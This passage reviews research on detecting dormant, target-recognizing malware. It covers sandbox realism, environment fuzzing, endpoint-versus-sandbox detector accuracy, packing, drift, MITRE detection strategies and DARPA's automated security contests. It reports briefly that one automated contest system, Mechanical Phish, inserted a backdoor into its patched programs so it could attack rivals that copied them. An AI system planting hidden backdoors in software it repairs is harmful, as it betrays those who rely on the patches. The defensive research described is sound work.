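The most direct response to evasion is to make a sandbox look like a computer in ordinary use. Defenders add documents and applications, hide their monitoring tools and supply false answers when a program looks for signs of analysis. Afianian and colleagues describe this work as mostly reactive, since attackers can always find a difference defenders have not yet removed. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) found that current sandboxes still differ measurably from computers with AI software installed, and that convincing imitation takes substantial resources.

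*PFUZZER*, by Bottura, D'Elia and Querzoni, gives an idea of how well defenses against evasion work. It reports a test on 146 malware samples that did nothing conspicuous in an ordinary run but became active when the researchers changed the environment. CAPE, an open-source sandbox with such defenses, classified about 68% of these samples as malware, 21% as suspicious and 12% as harmless. CAPE also uses static signatures, so some of the correct verdicts may have come from examining the files rather than observing their behavior.

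False answers can also disrupt the malware being studied. BluePill, an earlier system, hides an analysis environment by giving programs answers its developers chose in advance. The researchers compared it with their own system, PFUZZER, on 344 samples that were already active without help. BluePill recorded less activity on 28 of them, apparently because its interference disrupted the programs.

Making a sandbox realistic rarely exposes a plain trigger check or unlocks a keyed payload on its own, because even a perfect imitation of an ordinary office computer won't match if the malware checks for a particular company.

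### Comparing runs in several environments

Defenders can also run a program in several environments and compare what it does in each. If the program connects to a server in one environment and exits immediately in another, it is probably reacting to some difference between them. Defenders don't have to know in advance what the program checks for.

The main difficulty is separating a meaningful difference in behavior from ordinary variation, which Avllazagaj and colleagues found to be large. One solution is to change only one feature between runs. When Maffia and colleagues did this with three common checks for debuggers, only 4% of the samples behaved the same in both runs. Such a consistent difference is good evidence that the malware was using the result of the check.

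This method can expose a plain trigger check if at least one of the environments satisfies it. The traces then show the attack and the conditions under which it occurs. If none of the environments belongs to the target, the program does the same harmless things in all of them, and its consistent behavior makes it look safe.

A keyed payload produces the same uninformative result when the right environment is missing, and the analyst cannot read the harmful code in the file instead.

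### Exploring the branches a program did not take

An analyst can try to reach the code that a program would run in the right environment without having to find that environment. A program contains many branches, points where it does one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not. In an ordinary run, it takes one side of each branch. In path exploration, the analyst tries to see the other sides as well.

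Bottura and colleagues describe an early version of this method. The analysis system marks the information that a program reads from its surroundings and tracks it through the program. When a marked value decides a branch, the system saves the program's state. It then tries to calculate a value that would have sent the program down the other branch, and resumes from the saved state with that value. If the trigger check is simple, the calculation may directly reveal the value the malware checks for.

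A cruder method, forced execution, makes the program take the other side of a branch. This avoids the calculation, but the program may then lack data it would have had in a real run. It can crash or do things that could never happen on any computer.

Both methods require much more computation as branches accumulate. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a million possible paths. Attackers can also disguise which information a decision depends on. Afianian and colleagues recommended path exploration in 2018 because it could in principle counter every type of evasion they had reviewed. Bottura and colleagues later considered the computational demands and inaccuracy of existing systems a serious obstacle to using them on real malware.

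*GOLDENEYE* (2014) deals directly with targeted attacks, in which malware examines a computer before infecting it. It aims to identify the environment the malware is designed to infect. This is more useful to a defender than knowing only that a program is malicious, because it may help identify the intended victims.

Path exploration fails on a keyed payload because the harmful code is unreadable without the key, and forcing a branch does not supply it. Calculating the right input requires working backward through a hash function or cipher, which cryptographers design to make that impractical.

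### Varying the environment automatically

A more recent approach adapts fuzzing, a software testing method in which a tool runs a program many times with altered inputs and keeps the alterations that lead to new behavior. To analyze malware, the tool alters what the program can learn about its surroundings. In later systems, a language model proposes these alterations.

Gorter, Giuffrida and van der Kouwe (2023) built a system of this kind, *Enviral*. It first records a normal run of the program. If the program looks for a known sign of analysis, Enviral hides that sign in the next run. If the purpose of a check is unclear, Enviral changes the result it returns and keeps the change only if the program then does more.

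Researchers tested Enviral on 8,440 malicious programs, allowing 2.5 seconds for each run and 50 seconds for each program. It produced additional activity in 26.1% of them. That activity was not necessarily harmful, because a program that passes one check may just go on to the next. The researchers had no independent record of what each program would do if fully activated, so they could not report how often Enviral had reached a program's harmful code.

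PFUZZER can also return to an earlier environment and try different changes when a series of changes leads nowhere. Bottura and colleagues selected 1,078 of 315,231 samples, mostly by searching for code that suggested sensitivity to the environment, and gave each ten minutes.

| Result with PFUZZER | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active from the start, minor additions | 142 | 13% |
| Active from the start, major new behavior | 169 | 16% |
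| Inactive at first, then clearly malicious | 146 | 14% |
| Active from the start, nothing new | 344 | 32% |
| Inconclusive | 277 | 26% |

PFUZZER revealed more conspicuous behavior in 457 samples, or 42%. This percentage doesn't measure how common such malware is, because the researchers deliberately chose samples likely to react to their surroundings. But the result shows that a program can attack in an ordinary sandbox and still hide part of its behavior. One sample, for example, ran its code in either of two ways, depending on the user account's privileges.

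In a comparison on 895 of these samples, PFUZZER found more activity than Enviral on 393 and less on 22. The researchers also criticized the earlier evaluation of Enviral, arguing that 2.5 seconds was too short to characterize a program's behavior and that the number of additional system calls was a poor measure of progress. They designed the measure used in their own comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing, but PFUZZER's lead was large.

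PFUZZER needed a modest number of runs, usually four to six to find something new and 16 to 29 to find the environment that produced the most activity. Lengthening each run from 55 to 80 seconds didn't help. Fewer runs fitted into the ten minutes, and PFUZZER found less activity in 141 of the 457 samples.

This approach can expose a plain trigger check when the required change is among those the tool tries. It works best when the malware makes several checks in turn and does something observable after passing each one. If there are three checks with 100 possible answers each, a tool that can detect when it has passed a check can solve them one at a time, in at most 300 attempts. Bottura and colleagues acknowledge that PFUZZER may struggle with malware that expects one very specific value, such as a particular username. They suggest that the tool could sometimes find the value by monitoring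 the comparisons the program makes.

A keyed payload removes both of these advantages. If the program combines the same three answers into one key, one wrong answer produces garbage, just as three wrong ones do. The tool gets no sign that it is close, so automatic variation amounts to guessing the key and may require trying all million combinations. The program also doesn't need to compare the answers with a readable value, so there may be nothing for the tool to copy.

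### What a silent run can mean

A sandbox run without harmful behavior is good evidence that a file is not ordinary malware. Suppose 1% of the files a defender examines are ordinary malware, and the sandbox triggers harmful behavior in 90% of that malware. If a file shows no harmful behavior, the chance that it is malicious falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

Suppose instead that the 1% are malicious programs that activate only on a target the sandbox does not resemble. Like harmless programs, they do nothing malicious in any run, so a clean run leaves the chance that a program is malicious at 1%. Repeating the run in ten more environments does not change that chance unless one of them has the features the malware checks for.

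Malware can also be inactive in a sandbox for more mundane reasons. Of the 277 inconclusive samples in the PFUZZER study, 183 had problems such as missing files, a need for user input or a failure to start at all. Another 75 seemed to be evading analysis in a way that the researchers could not identify. Antivirus products or security professionals had already reported every sample as suspected malware, but a defender with an unfamiliar file has no such information. Maffia and colleagues were also unsure why roughly 5% of malware started in their sandbox but did very little. It might have detected the sandbox by an unknown technique, but they thought it more likely that the programs lacked a necessary component or could no longer reach their servers.

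*Needles in a Haystack*, by Graziano, Canali and colleagues, reports that malware samples from several famous targeted attacks, including samples of the espionage program Regin, had reached a public sandbox months or even years before their discovery. A defender who keeps such files can run them again after forming a better guess about the target.

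## Machine-learning detectors on real computers

Sandboxes also supply most of the data used to train behavioral detectors. Developers run known malware and harmless programs in a sandbox, record a trace of each run, and train a model to tell the two groups apart. The model must then classify programs on endpoints, where people run many other kinds of software and earlier defenses have already removed the easily detected malware. Kaya and colleagues measured how much accuracy a detector loses when it moves from sandboxes to endpoints. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, in 2025.

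### One million traces from endpoints

Kaya and colleagues used about a million endpoint traces from the collection that Avllazagaj and colleagues had assembled with an antivirus company. The traces were recorded on customers' Windows computers in over 100 countries between January and July 2018. They came from the 26,000 programs, about 900 of them malicious, that the company's earlier defenses had failed to classify.

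For comparison, the researchers gathered sandbox traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs from the same period. Two commercial sandboxes had recorded these traces when the programs were new. Running the programs again would have been misleading, because old malware often stops working once its servers shut down. The researchers trained every model on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested it on later ones.

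They tried three published designs, all of which treat a trace like text. The simplest counts pairs of neighboring terms, such as two successive parts of a file's path. The second is a neural network that combines two ways of finding patterns in a sequence, and the third is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A detector on one computer has data from only one run, so the researchers judged each program by a single endpoint trace, drawn at random from the first day it appeared. They repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the results.

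The table shows the best design's true-positive rate when the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless programs.

| Training traces | Test traces | Standard training | Improved training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% | 69% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | 17% | 22% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | 49% | 52% |

After training on endpoint traces, the simplest design caught 49.5% of the malware on endpoints, while the two more complex designs caught about 43%.

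The 17% is inflated because the endpoint data contained so little malware that the researchers chose each model's settings by its results on the test data itself. A developer without endpoint data would have to choose them by results in a sandbox. When the researchers chose settings using the same sandbox that had supplied the training traces, the simplest design caught only 11.2% of endpoint malware after training in one sandbox and 7.5% after training in the other.

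Among 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises 250 false alarms. If it catches 17% of the malware, it also raises about 150 correct alarms, which is fewer than four in ten of all its alarms. If it catches 49%, it raises about 440 correct alarms, or more than six in ten.

A detector that catches about half of the malware that earlier stages missed is still useful. If those stages stop 95% of malware, catching 49% of the rest raises the total to about 97.5%. This helps explain why commercial products can do well in public tests while behavioral models do poorly in this one. The tests also differ because AV-Comparatives tested complete products on widespread malware, while Kaya and colleagues tested a single component on files that a complete product had let through.

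### Harder files and doubtful labels

Part of the drop in detection from 93% to 17% comes from harder malware rather than from the use of sandboxes. Earlier studies had tested behavioral detectors on malware of every kind, including files that a signature would have caught. Kaya and colleagues therefore changed the mix of malware families in their sandbox test to match the mix on endpoints. Detection fell from 93% to 63% with the same model, sandbox and false-positive rate. The harder mix thus accounts for about 30 points of the drop, and the remaining differences between sandbox and endpoint traces account for the other 46.

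Malware without a known family was the hardest to catch. Antivirus products recognize these files as malicious but cannot match them to a known family. Such files made up 24% of the malware in the endpoint test but only 5% in the sandbox test. The model trained on endpoint traces caught 24% of them, compared with 57% of the malware from known families. A program written for one victim may well have no known family, so the model's detection rate for such programs would probably be closer to 24% than to 57%, even if they attacked immediately.

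The harmless programs were also harder to classify. Microsoft published more of them than any other company, and nearly all of its files were updates for its antivirus program, Windows Defender. These updates make sensitive changes to the computer, as malware does, and the model gave them scores about two and a half times the average for harmless software.

Some labels were also doubtful. Kaya and colleagues counted a program as malicious if more than five antivirus engines flagged it. This rule mislabeled six of 19 training files from the game platform Roblox as malicious, which made the model more likely to classify later Roblox files as malware. More than a quarter of the programs in the endpoint test were borderline cases, flagged by at least one engine but fewer than 20. Many earlier studies discarded such files. When Kaya and colleagues did the same, detection by the endpoint-trained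 model rose from 49.5% to 66.9%, which shows how much excluding borderline files can improve a published result.

This way of labeling is a particular problem for target-recognizing malware. If antivirus companies never recognized such a program, the study counts it as harmless and would record a correct detection as a false positive.

### False lessons from sandboxes

Models also learn patterns that hold only in the sandbox. In one of the two sandboxes, the music program Spotify appeared in the traces of 3% of the training files, all of them malware. The sandbox's operator had apparently installed Spotify to make the machine look used, and malware that infects other programs had infected it. A model could therefore learn that contact with Spotify means malware. On endpoints, Spotify appeared in 0.2% of the programs' traces, and none of those programs was malicious. Kaya and colleagues found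 more than 100 such accidental clues.

Harmless programs also behave differently in different environments. Roblox's launcher downloads game files or starts a game, depending on what the user clicks. In one sandbox it only wrote a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet connection, and neither sandbox recorded it starting a game. A detector trained on those traces would have no example of the launcher starting a game, even though this is an ordinary use of the program on customers' computers.

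The false lesson that matters most for dormant malware is that the model learned to treat very short traces as a sign of malware. Malware that evades a sandbox tends to stop early, so very short sandbox traces came disproportionately from malware. On endpoints, very short traces were no more likely than others to come from malware.

Kaya and colleagues compared nine malware families that did less in the sandbox than on endpoints, and were probably evading the sandbox, with 21 families that did more in the sandbox. In the sandbox, the sandbox-trained model caught 90% of the probably evasive malware and 83% of the rest. On endpoints, it caught 20% and 23%, so it was no longer better at catching the probably evasive malware. The small difference between the endpoint rates could be chance, because they are based on only 169 programs.

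A high sandbox score on evasive malware can therefore mean that the detector has learned to flag programs that do very little. On endpoints, inactivity is not a reliable sign of dormant target-recognizing malware, because about a fifth of all endpoint traces contained fewer than ten actions, and most of those came from harmless software.

One small result suggests that a malware run can look suspicious to a detector even without the usual signs of compromise. Kaya and colleagues found none of the WannaCry ransomware's well-known signs in 2.3% of its endpoint traces. The endpoint-trained model gave these traces an average score of 52%, compared with 97% for other WannaCry traces and 13% for harmless programs. The model probably detected preparatory steps that it had learned from other WannaCry runs. A detector would have no earlier runs to learn from if the malware were made for one victim,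 unless its author reused parts of older malware.

### What better training recovered

To address the causes they had found, the researchers first changed the sandbox-trained model's mix of training malware to resemble the mix on endpoints, which raised detection on endpoints from 16.7% to 20.0%. They then trained the model to represent two traces of the same program similarly when the traces came from different sandboxes. This made it less likely to rely on features of either sandbox, and detection rose to 21.6%. But Kaya and colleagues report on their project's website that this model's detection rate fell from 93% to 69% in the sandbox that had supplied its training traces.

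For the endpoint-trained model, they replaced the yes-or-no labels of borderline programs with degrees of suspicion, based on how many antivirus engines had flagged each program. Together with the training on paired traces, this raised detection from 49.5% to 51.8%. The test included only about 400 malicious programs, so the model caught nine more than before.

Another remedy was to have the model skip traces unlike those it had trained on. This helped little, because too many endpoint traces differed from the training data. The sandbox-trained model reached a detection rate of 26% on the traces it classified only by skipping 68% of the malicious endpoint traces and 46% of the harmless ones.

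Training on paired traces could in principle help detect dormant malware, because it teaches a model what a program's dormant runs have in common with its attacks. But this training requires a recording of an attack, and for malware with a single victim, that recording exists only if the victim's computer made one.

### The age of the data and the search for newer results

The endpoint traces date from 2018 and come from one company's customers. They cover only Windows and contain no network activity, which would have shown malware contacting its operators. Kaya and colleagues argue that the gap between sandboxes and endpoints matters more than the particular threats of the time. Their argument is reasonable for the direction of the result, but the percentages could be quite different with current software and malware.

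A security company also has far more endpoint data than the researchers did. In a separate experiment, the endpoint-trained model detected 35% of the malware with a quarter of the training data, 41% with half and 46% with all of it. Each doubling added five or six points. At that rate, a company would need several hundred times as much data to reach 95%, and such gains usually shrink as a model improves. Kaya and colleagues doubt that more data alone would close the gap.

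The most common families in the test were widespread criminal malware, such as the Emotet banking trojan and the GandCrab ransomware. The 49% detection rate therefore applies to malware that attacked many of the computers it reached. If a dormant program's trace looks just like a harmless program's, a detector set to a 1% false-positive rate will flag it about 1% of the time.

No outside group seems to have repeated the measurement or improved on it. Kaya and colleagues have a website where anyone can submit a detector to be tested on the endpoint traces. In January 2026, the site's leaderboard listed only the team's own six entries, the best of which scored 51.8%.

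Newer studies support parts of the finding. *Whetstones* (2026) tested a detector that learns what is normal on one computer and flags departures from it. When its thresholds were set on a physical computer, the detector wrongly flagged 92% of harmless activity on virtual machines. Training it on several machines and then observing each new one for 20 minutes reduced this to 3.84%, still nearly four times the false-alarm rate at which Kaya and colleagues compared their models. Local calibration therefore helps, but the defender must know that the computer is clean during those 20 minutes.

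The best recent detection rates come from sandboxes again. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro read sandbox reports on 4,307 malicious files and write rules to detect behavior it found suspicious. They kept only rules that flagged none of about 7,000 harmless programs. This check mattered because the language model judging reports by itself caught 96% of malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless files, while the rules alone caught 94.2% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. Combined with a static model and the language model's own verdict, the rules caught 96.4% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.03% of harmless files.

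Saul and colleagues expect such rules to avoid relying on accidental clues, because a language model can identify Spotify as a music service. This is plausible, but they did not test the rules on endpoint traces. Most of their malware also dates from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini's training data may have included information about it. They checked this with malware from 2026 and found almost the same detection rate, 93.9%, but they had no new harmless files to measure false alarms.

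### Packed files and what static models learn from them

A static model avoids the problem of varying behavior because it never runs the file. Its main difficulty is packing, in which a tool compresses or encrypts a program, which then restores itself when it runs. Like a keyed payload, a packed program hides its code from static analysis, but it normally contains everything it needs to unpack itself.

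*When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examines what static models learn from packed files. In a security company's data from 2015 to 2018, about 75% of the malicious files were packed, but so were as many as half of the harmless ones. A classifier trained on packed malware and unpacked harmless files learned to detect packing. When the researchers packed the harmless files with one set of tools and the malware with another, the classifier learned to recognize the tools.

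Commercial products had the same weakness. The researchers used a commercial tool to pack 613 harmless programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10, then submitted them to VirusTotal. At least five of the six engines that relied on static machine learning flagged 553 of them as malicious. Such engines might well flag a keyed payload too, but for the same reason they flag harmless packed programs.

The classifier did better when trained on malicious and harmless files packed by the same tools. It separated the two groups fairly well, because most packing tools leave some traces of the original program. This did not carry over to unfamiliar tools. For three of the tools the researchers tried, leaving the tool out of the training data made the classifier wrongly flag 44%, 47% and 83% of the harmless files packed with it. A classifier trained on all of their tools still missed 42% of the packed malware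 that the security company had collected from customers.

In a final test, the researchers fully encrypted every program in the same way. The classifier could no longer tell malicious programs from harmless ones, as the theory of encrypted payloads predicts. Unlike a keyed payload, these programs decrypted themselves on any computer, so a sandbox could still have exposed them.

These experiments are partly out of date. Developers have since added features to static models, including details of a file's digital signature and 88 kinds of error that occur when a program tries to read a malformed file. These details lie outside the encrypted part and can still count against the file. Joyce and colleagues also trained their model on far more files. Nobody seems to have repeated the full series of packing experiments on a current commercial detector, so it is unclear how much of the old bias remains.

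*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 static detectors under identical conditions. It measured how well they kept recognizing malware as the researchers altered more and more of its bytes without changing what it did. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model built on features chosen by experts scored 0.80. One neural network that read the raw bytes scored 0.79, but several others that had been nearly as accurate on unaltered files scored below 0.2. The test used only unpacked files, so even the best score is little evidence of how well a detector would handle encrypted ones.

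### Drift, and why retraining may not help

Detectors also lose accuracy because software changes after training, a problem researchers call concept drift. The effect is small over a few weeks. Joyce and colleagues saw little sign of it in the twelve weeks after their training data ended, except on new malware families.

The loss is clear over longer periods. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are genuine. A perfect detector scores 1. All three rows are for static models that use features chosen by experts. The middle row comes from *AsmRAG* (2026), which used malware from 2023 and 2024.

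| Study | Time between tests | Early F1 | Later F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saul and colleagues | About one year | 0.975 | 0.91 |
| *AsmRAG* | Up to 18 months | 0.948 | 0.905 |
| Ponte and colleagues | One to more than four years | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The bottom row probably overstates the effect of time, because the later files also came from a different collection. Performance still fell less with the expert features than with the alternatives. In the same comparison, the score of a well-known neural network that reads raw bytes fell from 0.99 to 0.52.

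Security companies retrain their models over time, and this improves detection. In the data that Saul and colleagues used, adding a small sample of newly labeled files each month raised the average F1 from 0.966, for a static model, to 0.978. But somebody has to discover and label new malware before a model can learn from it. A program made for one victim may never enter the training data, in which case it remains a new family to the detector however often the company retrains.

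Static models also do worst on new malware families. In the first month of testing, the static model missed 50% of malware from families absent from its training data, compared with 4% from familiar families. The language model's behavioral rules missed 24% from new families and 5% from familiar ones. Attackers often reuse old techniques in new code, and the rules can recognize those techniques when the code runs.

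Dormancy removes that advantage. Saul and colleagues found that most sandbox reports for the malware their rules missed were nearly empty, because the program had evaded the sandbox or crashed. They suggest that static analysis should fill this gap, and on average it did, since the combined system caught more than either part. But the system decides by majority vote, so it can miss a dormant program even when the static model flags it. The rules match nothing in the empty report and vote "harmless", and the language model, which uses the same report, may well do the same, outvoting the only detector that examined the file. A system built for dormant malware would have to treat an empty report as an abstention.

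### What the target's own computer shows

In October 2025, MITRE added two proposals to ATT&CK for detecting target-recognizing malware on the target itself, where the malware has to act. *Environmental Keying Discovery-to-Decryption Behavioral Chain Detection Strategy* covers keyed payloads by looking for a burst of queries about the computer and its network, then signs of decryption, then new code starting to run, all within a few minutes. *Multi-Platform Execution Guardrails Environmental Validation Detection Strategy* applies the same idea to guardrails in general.

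Each of these events is common in harmless software. An installer may examine the computer, decrypt a license and start a program. The proposals therefore rely on the combination of events and its timing. They leave many settings to the defender, including how many queries count as a burst and which administrators have good reason to make them. MITRE also advises organizations to list the features of their own network that an attacker might check for. The intended victim can make this list much better than a security company that has never seen the network.

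The sequence fits keyed payloads better than plain trigger checks. A keyed payload has to decrypt something, which may leave a sign in the computer's logs. A plain trigger check only compares a value, and ordinary logs do not record such comparisons. The defender then sees only a burst of queries followed by new activity, a pattern that is much more common in harmless software than the full sequence is.

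On a bystander's computer, the malware makes its queries and tries to decrypt its payload, but no new code starts, so a rule that requires the complete sequence will raise an alert only on the target. Alerting after the first two steps could warn bystanders too, and perhaps lead to the malware's discovery before it reaches its victim, but it would also produce more false alarms.

Neither proposal includes a measured detection rate or false-alarm rate, and nobody seems to have published either since. The false-alarm rate would have to be very low. Suppose a company's computers start 100,000 unfamiliar programs a day and the rule wrongly flags one in 10,000. Analysts would receive ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, while the company might face one real attack of this kind in that year or none.

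The closest measurement from real organizations is in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), which reports on a broader system, an AI agent that looks for attacks other detectors have missed. Customers in 208 organizations graded 1,088 alerts of their own choosing and judged 80.1% genuine. One of the main causes of false alerts was harmless work by administrators that resembled an attack. The result shows that an AI system can raise mostly useful alarms on live networks, but its detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many attacks it missed.

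### Whether an alarm on the target comes in time

All of these signs appear only once the malware is running. The detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested classify a program only after it has finished, using its complete trace. More than four fifths of the endpoint traces came from runs of under 90 seconds. A detector that had to classify a program halfway through its run would have less evidence, so the researchers regard their detection rates as an upper limit for detecting malware while it is still running.

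Waiting until later in an attack also makes alarms more reliable. Of the alerts that Microsoft's customers graded, 73% of those about an attacker's first entry were genuine, compared with 81% of those about later stages. Early signs often resembled an unusual but harmless login, while later alerts could draw on several pieces of evidence.

The usefulness of a late alarm depends on what the malware does. Ransomware can encrypt a victim's important files within minutes, and a program that damages machinery may need only one successful run. Espionage usually takes longer. FireEye noticed the SolarWinds attackers only after they had been active for months, but the discovery still ended the theft and led investigators to the other victims. If a keyed payload would steal documents over a year, detecting it on the second day would prevent most of the harm.

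A defender can gain time by pausing a suspicious program automatically instead of waiting for an analyst. This is easier to justify on a computer that controls machinery and rarely runs anything new than on an office computer, where each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. Pausing works only if the detector reacts to the decryption or the first harmful step, without waiting for the complete trace.

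An alarm on the target can also help other defenders. *FDM* (2026) describes how current products send a suspicious file to the vendor when a behavioral model on the computer scores it high enough, and the vendor then updates the protection of all its customers. For malware with a single victim, the update helps only against later programs that share its code. If the victim preserves the computer, investigators can learn more from the machine itself, because it still has the features that unlock a keyed payload.

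## What DARPA's automated security contests showed

If malware reveals itself only when it acts on its target, a defender may have little time to respond. Automated program analysis could help earlier by working out what a program can do before it does it. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has held two large contests for systems that analyze software without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in 2016 and the AI Cyber Challenge in 2025.

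In both contests, the systems looked for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in legitimate software that an attacker can exploit, and tried to repair them. The results show how quickly and thoroughly machines can analyze programs, but neither contest tested how well they detect malware.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams entered the first contest, according to DARPA's *CGC*. Seven reached the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records that the final ran for 96 rounds in a little over nine hours. The teams could only watch while their systems played.

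Each system received the same compiled programs, which the organizers had written for the contest and seeded with flaws. A system could attack its rivals by submitting an input that took control of their copy of a program or extracted secret data from it, and could defend itself by submitting a repaired version of its own copy. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Mechanical Phish* that DARPA also built a simplified operating system for the event. Programs could make only seven kinds of request to it, compared with more than 300 on Linux.

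Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, the third-placed team's long account of the contest, gives the scoring rule. In each round, a system's score for each program was

$$A \times S \times E$$

where $A$ ran from 0 to 100 and measured whether the program still worked properly and fast enough. $S$ was 2 if no rival had exploited the program in that round and 1 otherwise. $E$ ran from 1 to 2 and rose with the number of rivals the system had exploited, so that a successful attack on two of the six gave 1.33. Installing a patch set $A$ to zero for one round. Brumley (2018), whose company built the winning system, notes that a system therefore also had to decide when a patch was not worth installing.

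| System | Final score | Programs it exploited | Programs on which rivals exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

The final scores are a poor measure of how well the systems analyzed programs. Mayhem won the $2 million first prize although a fault kept it offline for most of the second half. Mechanical Phish exploited the most programs and had the fewest of its own exploited by rivals, but it patched almost everything and lost about 17,000 points while its patches were being installed. Team Shellphish calculated that an entry that connected and then did nothing would have scored 255,678 points, enough for third place.

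Doing nothing would have worked so well because the systems seldom managed to attack. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) counts successful attacks on only 20 of 87 vulnerable programs. (Team Shellphish puts the total number of programs at 82.)

DARPA presented the contest mainly as a demonstration of speed. It said that flaws typically went uncorrected for ten months, and set machines the goal of finding and patching them "within seconds" (DARPA, 2016). The systems produced working attacks and repairs within hours for programs nobody outside the organizing team had seen, which was new. But the programs were small, and the operating system had none of the complexity of a real one.

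### Random testing and symbolic reasoning

Every finalist used the same free tool for fuzzing, a random testing method that some malware sandboxes have since adapted. The tool altered a program's inputs and kept those that reached new code. Fuzzing is fast and works on fairly large programs, but it rarely gets past a check that very few inputs can pass. If a program does something unusual only when a message begins with a particular four-byte code, a random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering that behavior.

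Symbolic execution can solve such a check. It treats the input as an unknown quantity, like $x$ in algebra, and records the conditions that lead to each part of the program. A solver then looks for an input that meets those conditions. For the four-byte code, the solver can get the answer from the comparison itself. But symbolic execution soon becomes impractically slow if it has to cover every path through a program.

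Mechanical Phish combined the two methods in a component called Driller. The fuzzer explored the program first. Whenever it found an input that reached new code, the symbolic part retraced that run and looked for branches where the fuzzer had taken only one side. It then calculated an input that would take the other side, and the fuzzer continued from that input. This limited the symbolic analysis, which takes more computation than fuzzing, to the few places where fuzzing had failed.

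Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 of the 82 programs but turned only 15 of them into working attacks. The first number matters more for detecting dormant malware, because a defender needs to reach the hidden code, not exploit it. Still, the system found no usable flaw in about half of the programs, even though they were small.

Shellphish also played in the human contest held directly afterwards, and let Mechanical Phish observe how team members used each program. The system started from the team members' inputs and reached parts of the programs it could not have reached alone. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the system building on human input in this way.

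The same combination of methods could in principle expose a plain trigger check, and path exploration in malware sandboxes relies on similar reasoning. Malware is harder to detect for two reasons. First, a crash or a leaked secret was evidence of a flaw in the contest, but malware that steals files works as its author intended and doesn't crash, so the defender needs another way to recognize the harm. Second, the contest's simplified operating system had no files, and a program's only information about the outside world came from the messages it received. Target-recognizing malware can check any of thousands of features of a real computer, and an analysis system has to represent them all before it can reason about them.

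### Hidden functions in the finalists' own patches

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that one finalist, Mechanical Phish, added a backdoor to the programs it patched so that it could attack any rival that copied them. The rules let all teams download each other's patches, so every opposing system had a chance to find the backdoor.

No published account reports that any of the systems detected a backdoor, and they may not have looked for one. The rules allowed teams to protect their patches against analysis, and Team Shellphish considered its rivals' patches too dangerous for its own heavier tools. It gave them only a quick examination and knew of no team that did more. The episode is therefore an example of automated defenders leaving a file largely unexamined because examining it might disrupt them, and it doesn't show how well they could have detected a backdoor. The research defense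 SLIFER similarly lets through files that crash its analysis.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The second contest used real software. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, describes the earlier contest as a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture, and the new one as an attempt to secure open-source programs that hospitals, power companies and others depend on. The organizers planted flaws in widely used programs written in C and Java. The competing systems received the source code and had to find each flaw, prove it with an input that triggered it, and repair it.

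Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the most detailed account of the final. The competition began with 42 teams, and seven advanced from a semifinal in 2024. In the final, their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams earned up to six points for repairing a vulnerability and up to two for proving that one existed. Late submissions earned less, and frequent errors reduced the total.

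The table combines figures from DARPA (2024) and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected the number to 63, so some early accounts give lower percentages. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws instead of 18, with repairs for 12 of them. Better analysis was only part of the reason for the large improvement over the semifinal. The teams also had ten times as much credit for language models, and the organizers had changed a rule that penalized systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

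On average, a system submitted a repair within 45 minutes. DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be a proof, a repair, a verdict on a warning or a report linking several of these, and that seven teams could all succeed at the same one. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, including $82,000 on language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real, that DARPA counted. That is still modest for a serious flaw in important software, and a single team would have spent less, since the total covers seven teams paying for the same search.

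Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. As in 2016, reliability accounted for much of the difference. Three systems largely stopped scoring partway through. The Trail of Bits and Theori systems probably failed because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. The system built by Lacrosse, which finished last, stopped when its central scheduling computer ran out of memory.

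### What language models added

To find out how much the language models had contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same software three times, for up to six hours on each vulnerable entry point. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. It did worse on Java partly because those programs expected inputs with a more complex structure.

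The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to language models, because three teams that had added little else to basic fuzzing each found several of these flaws. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since nobody reran the systems without the models. Many of the researchers had also competed in the contest, most of them for the winning team.

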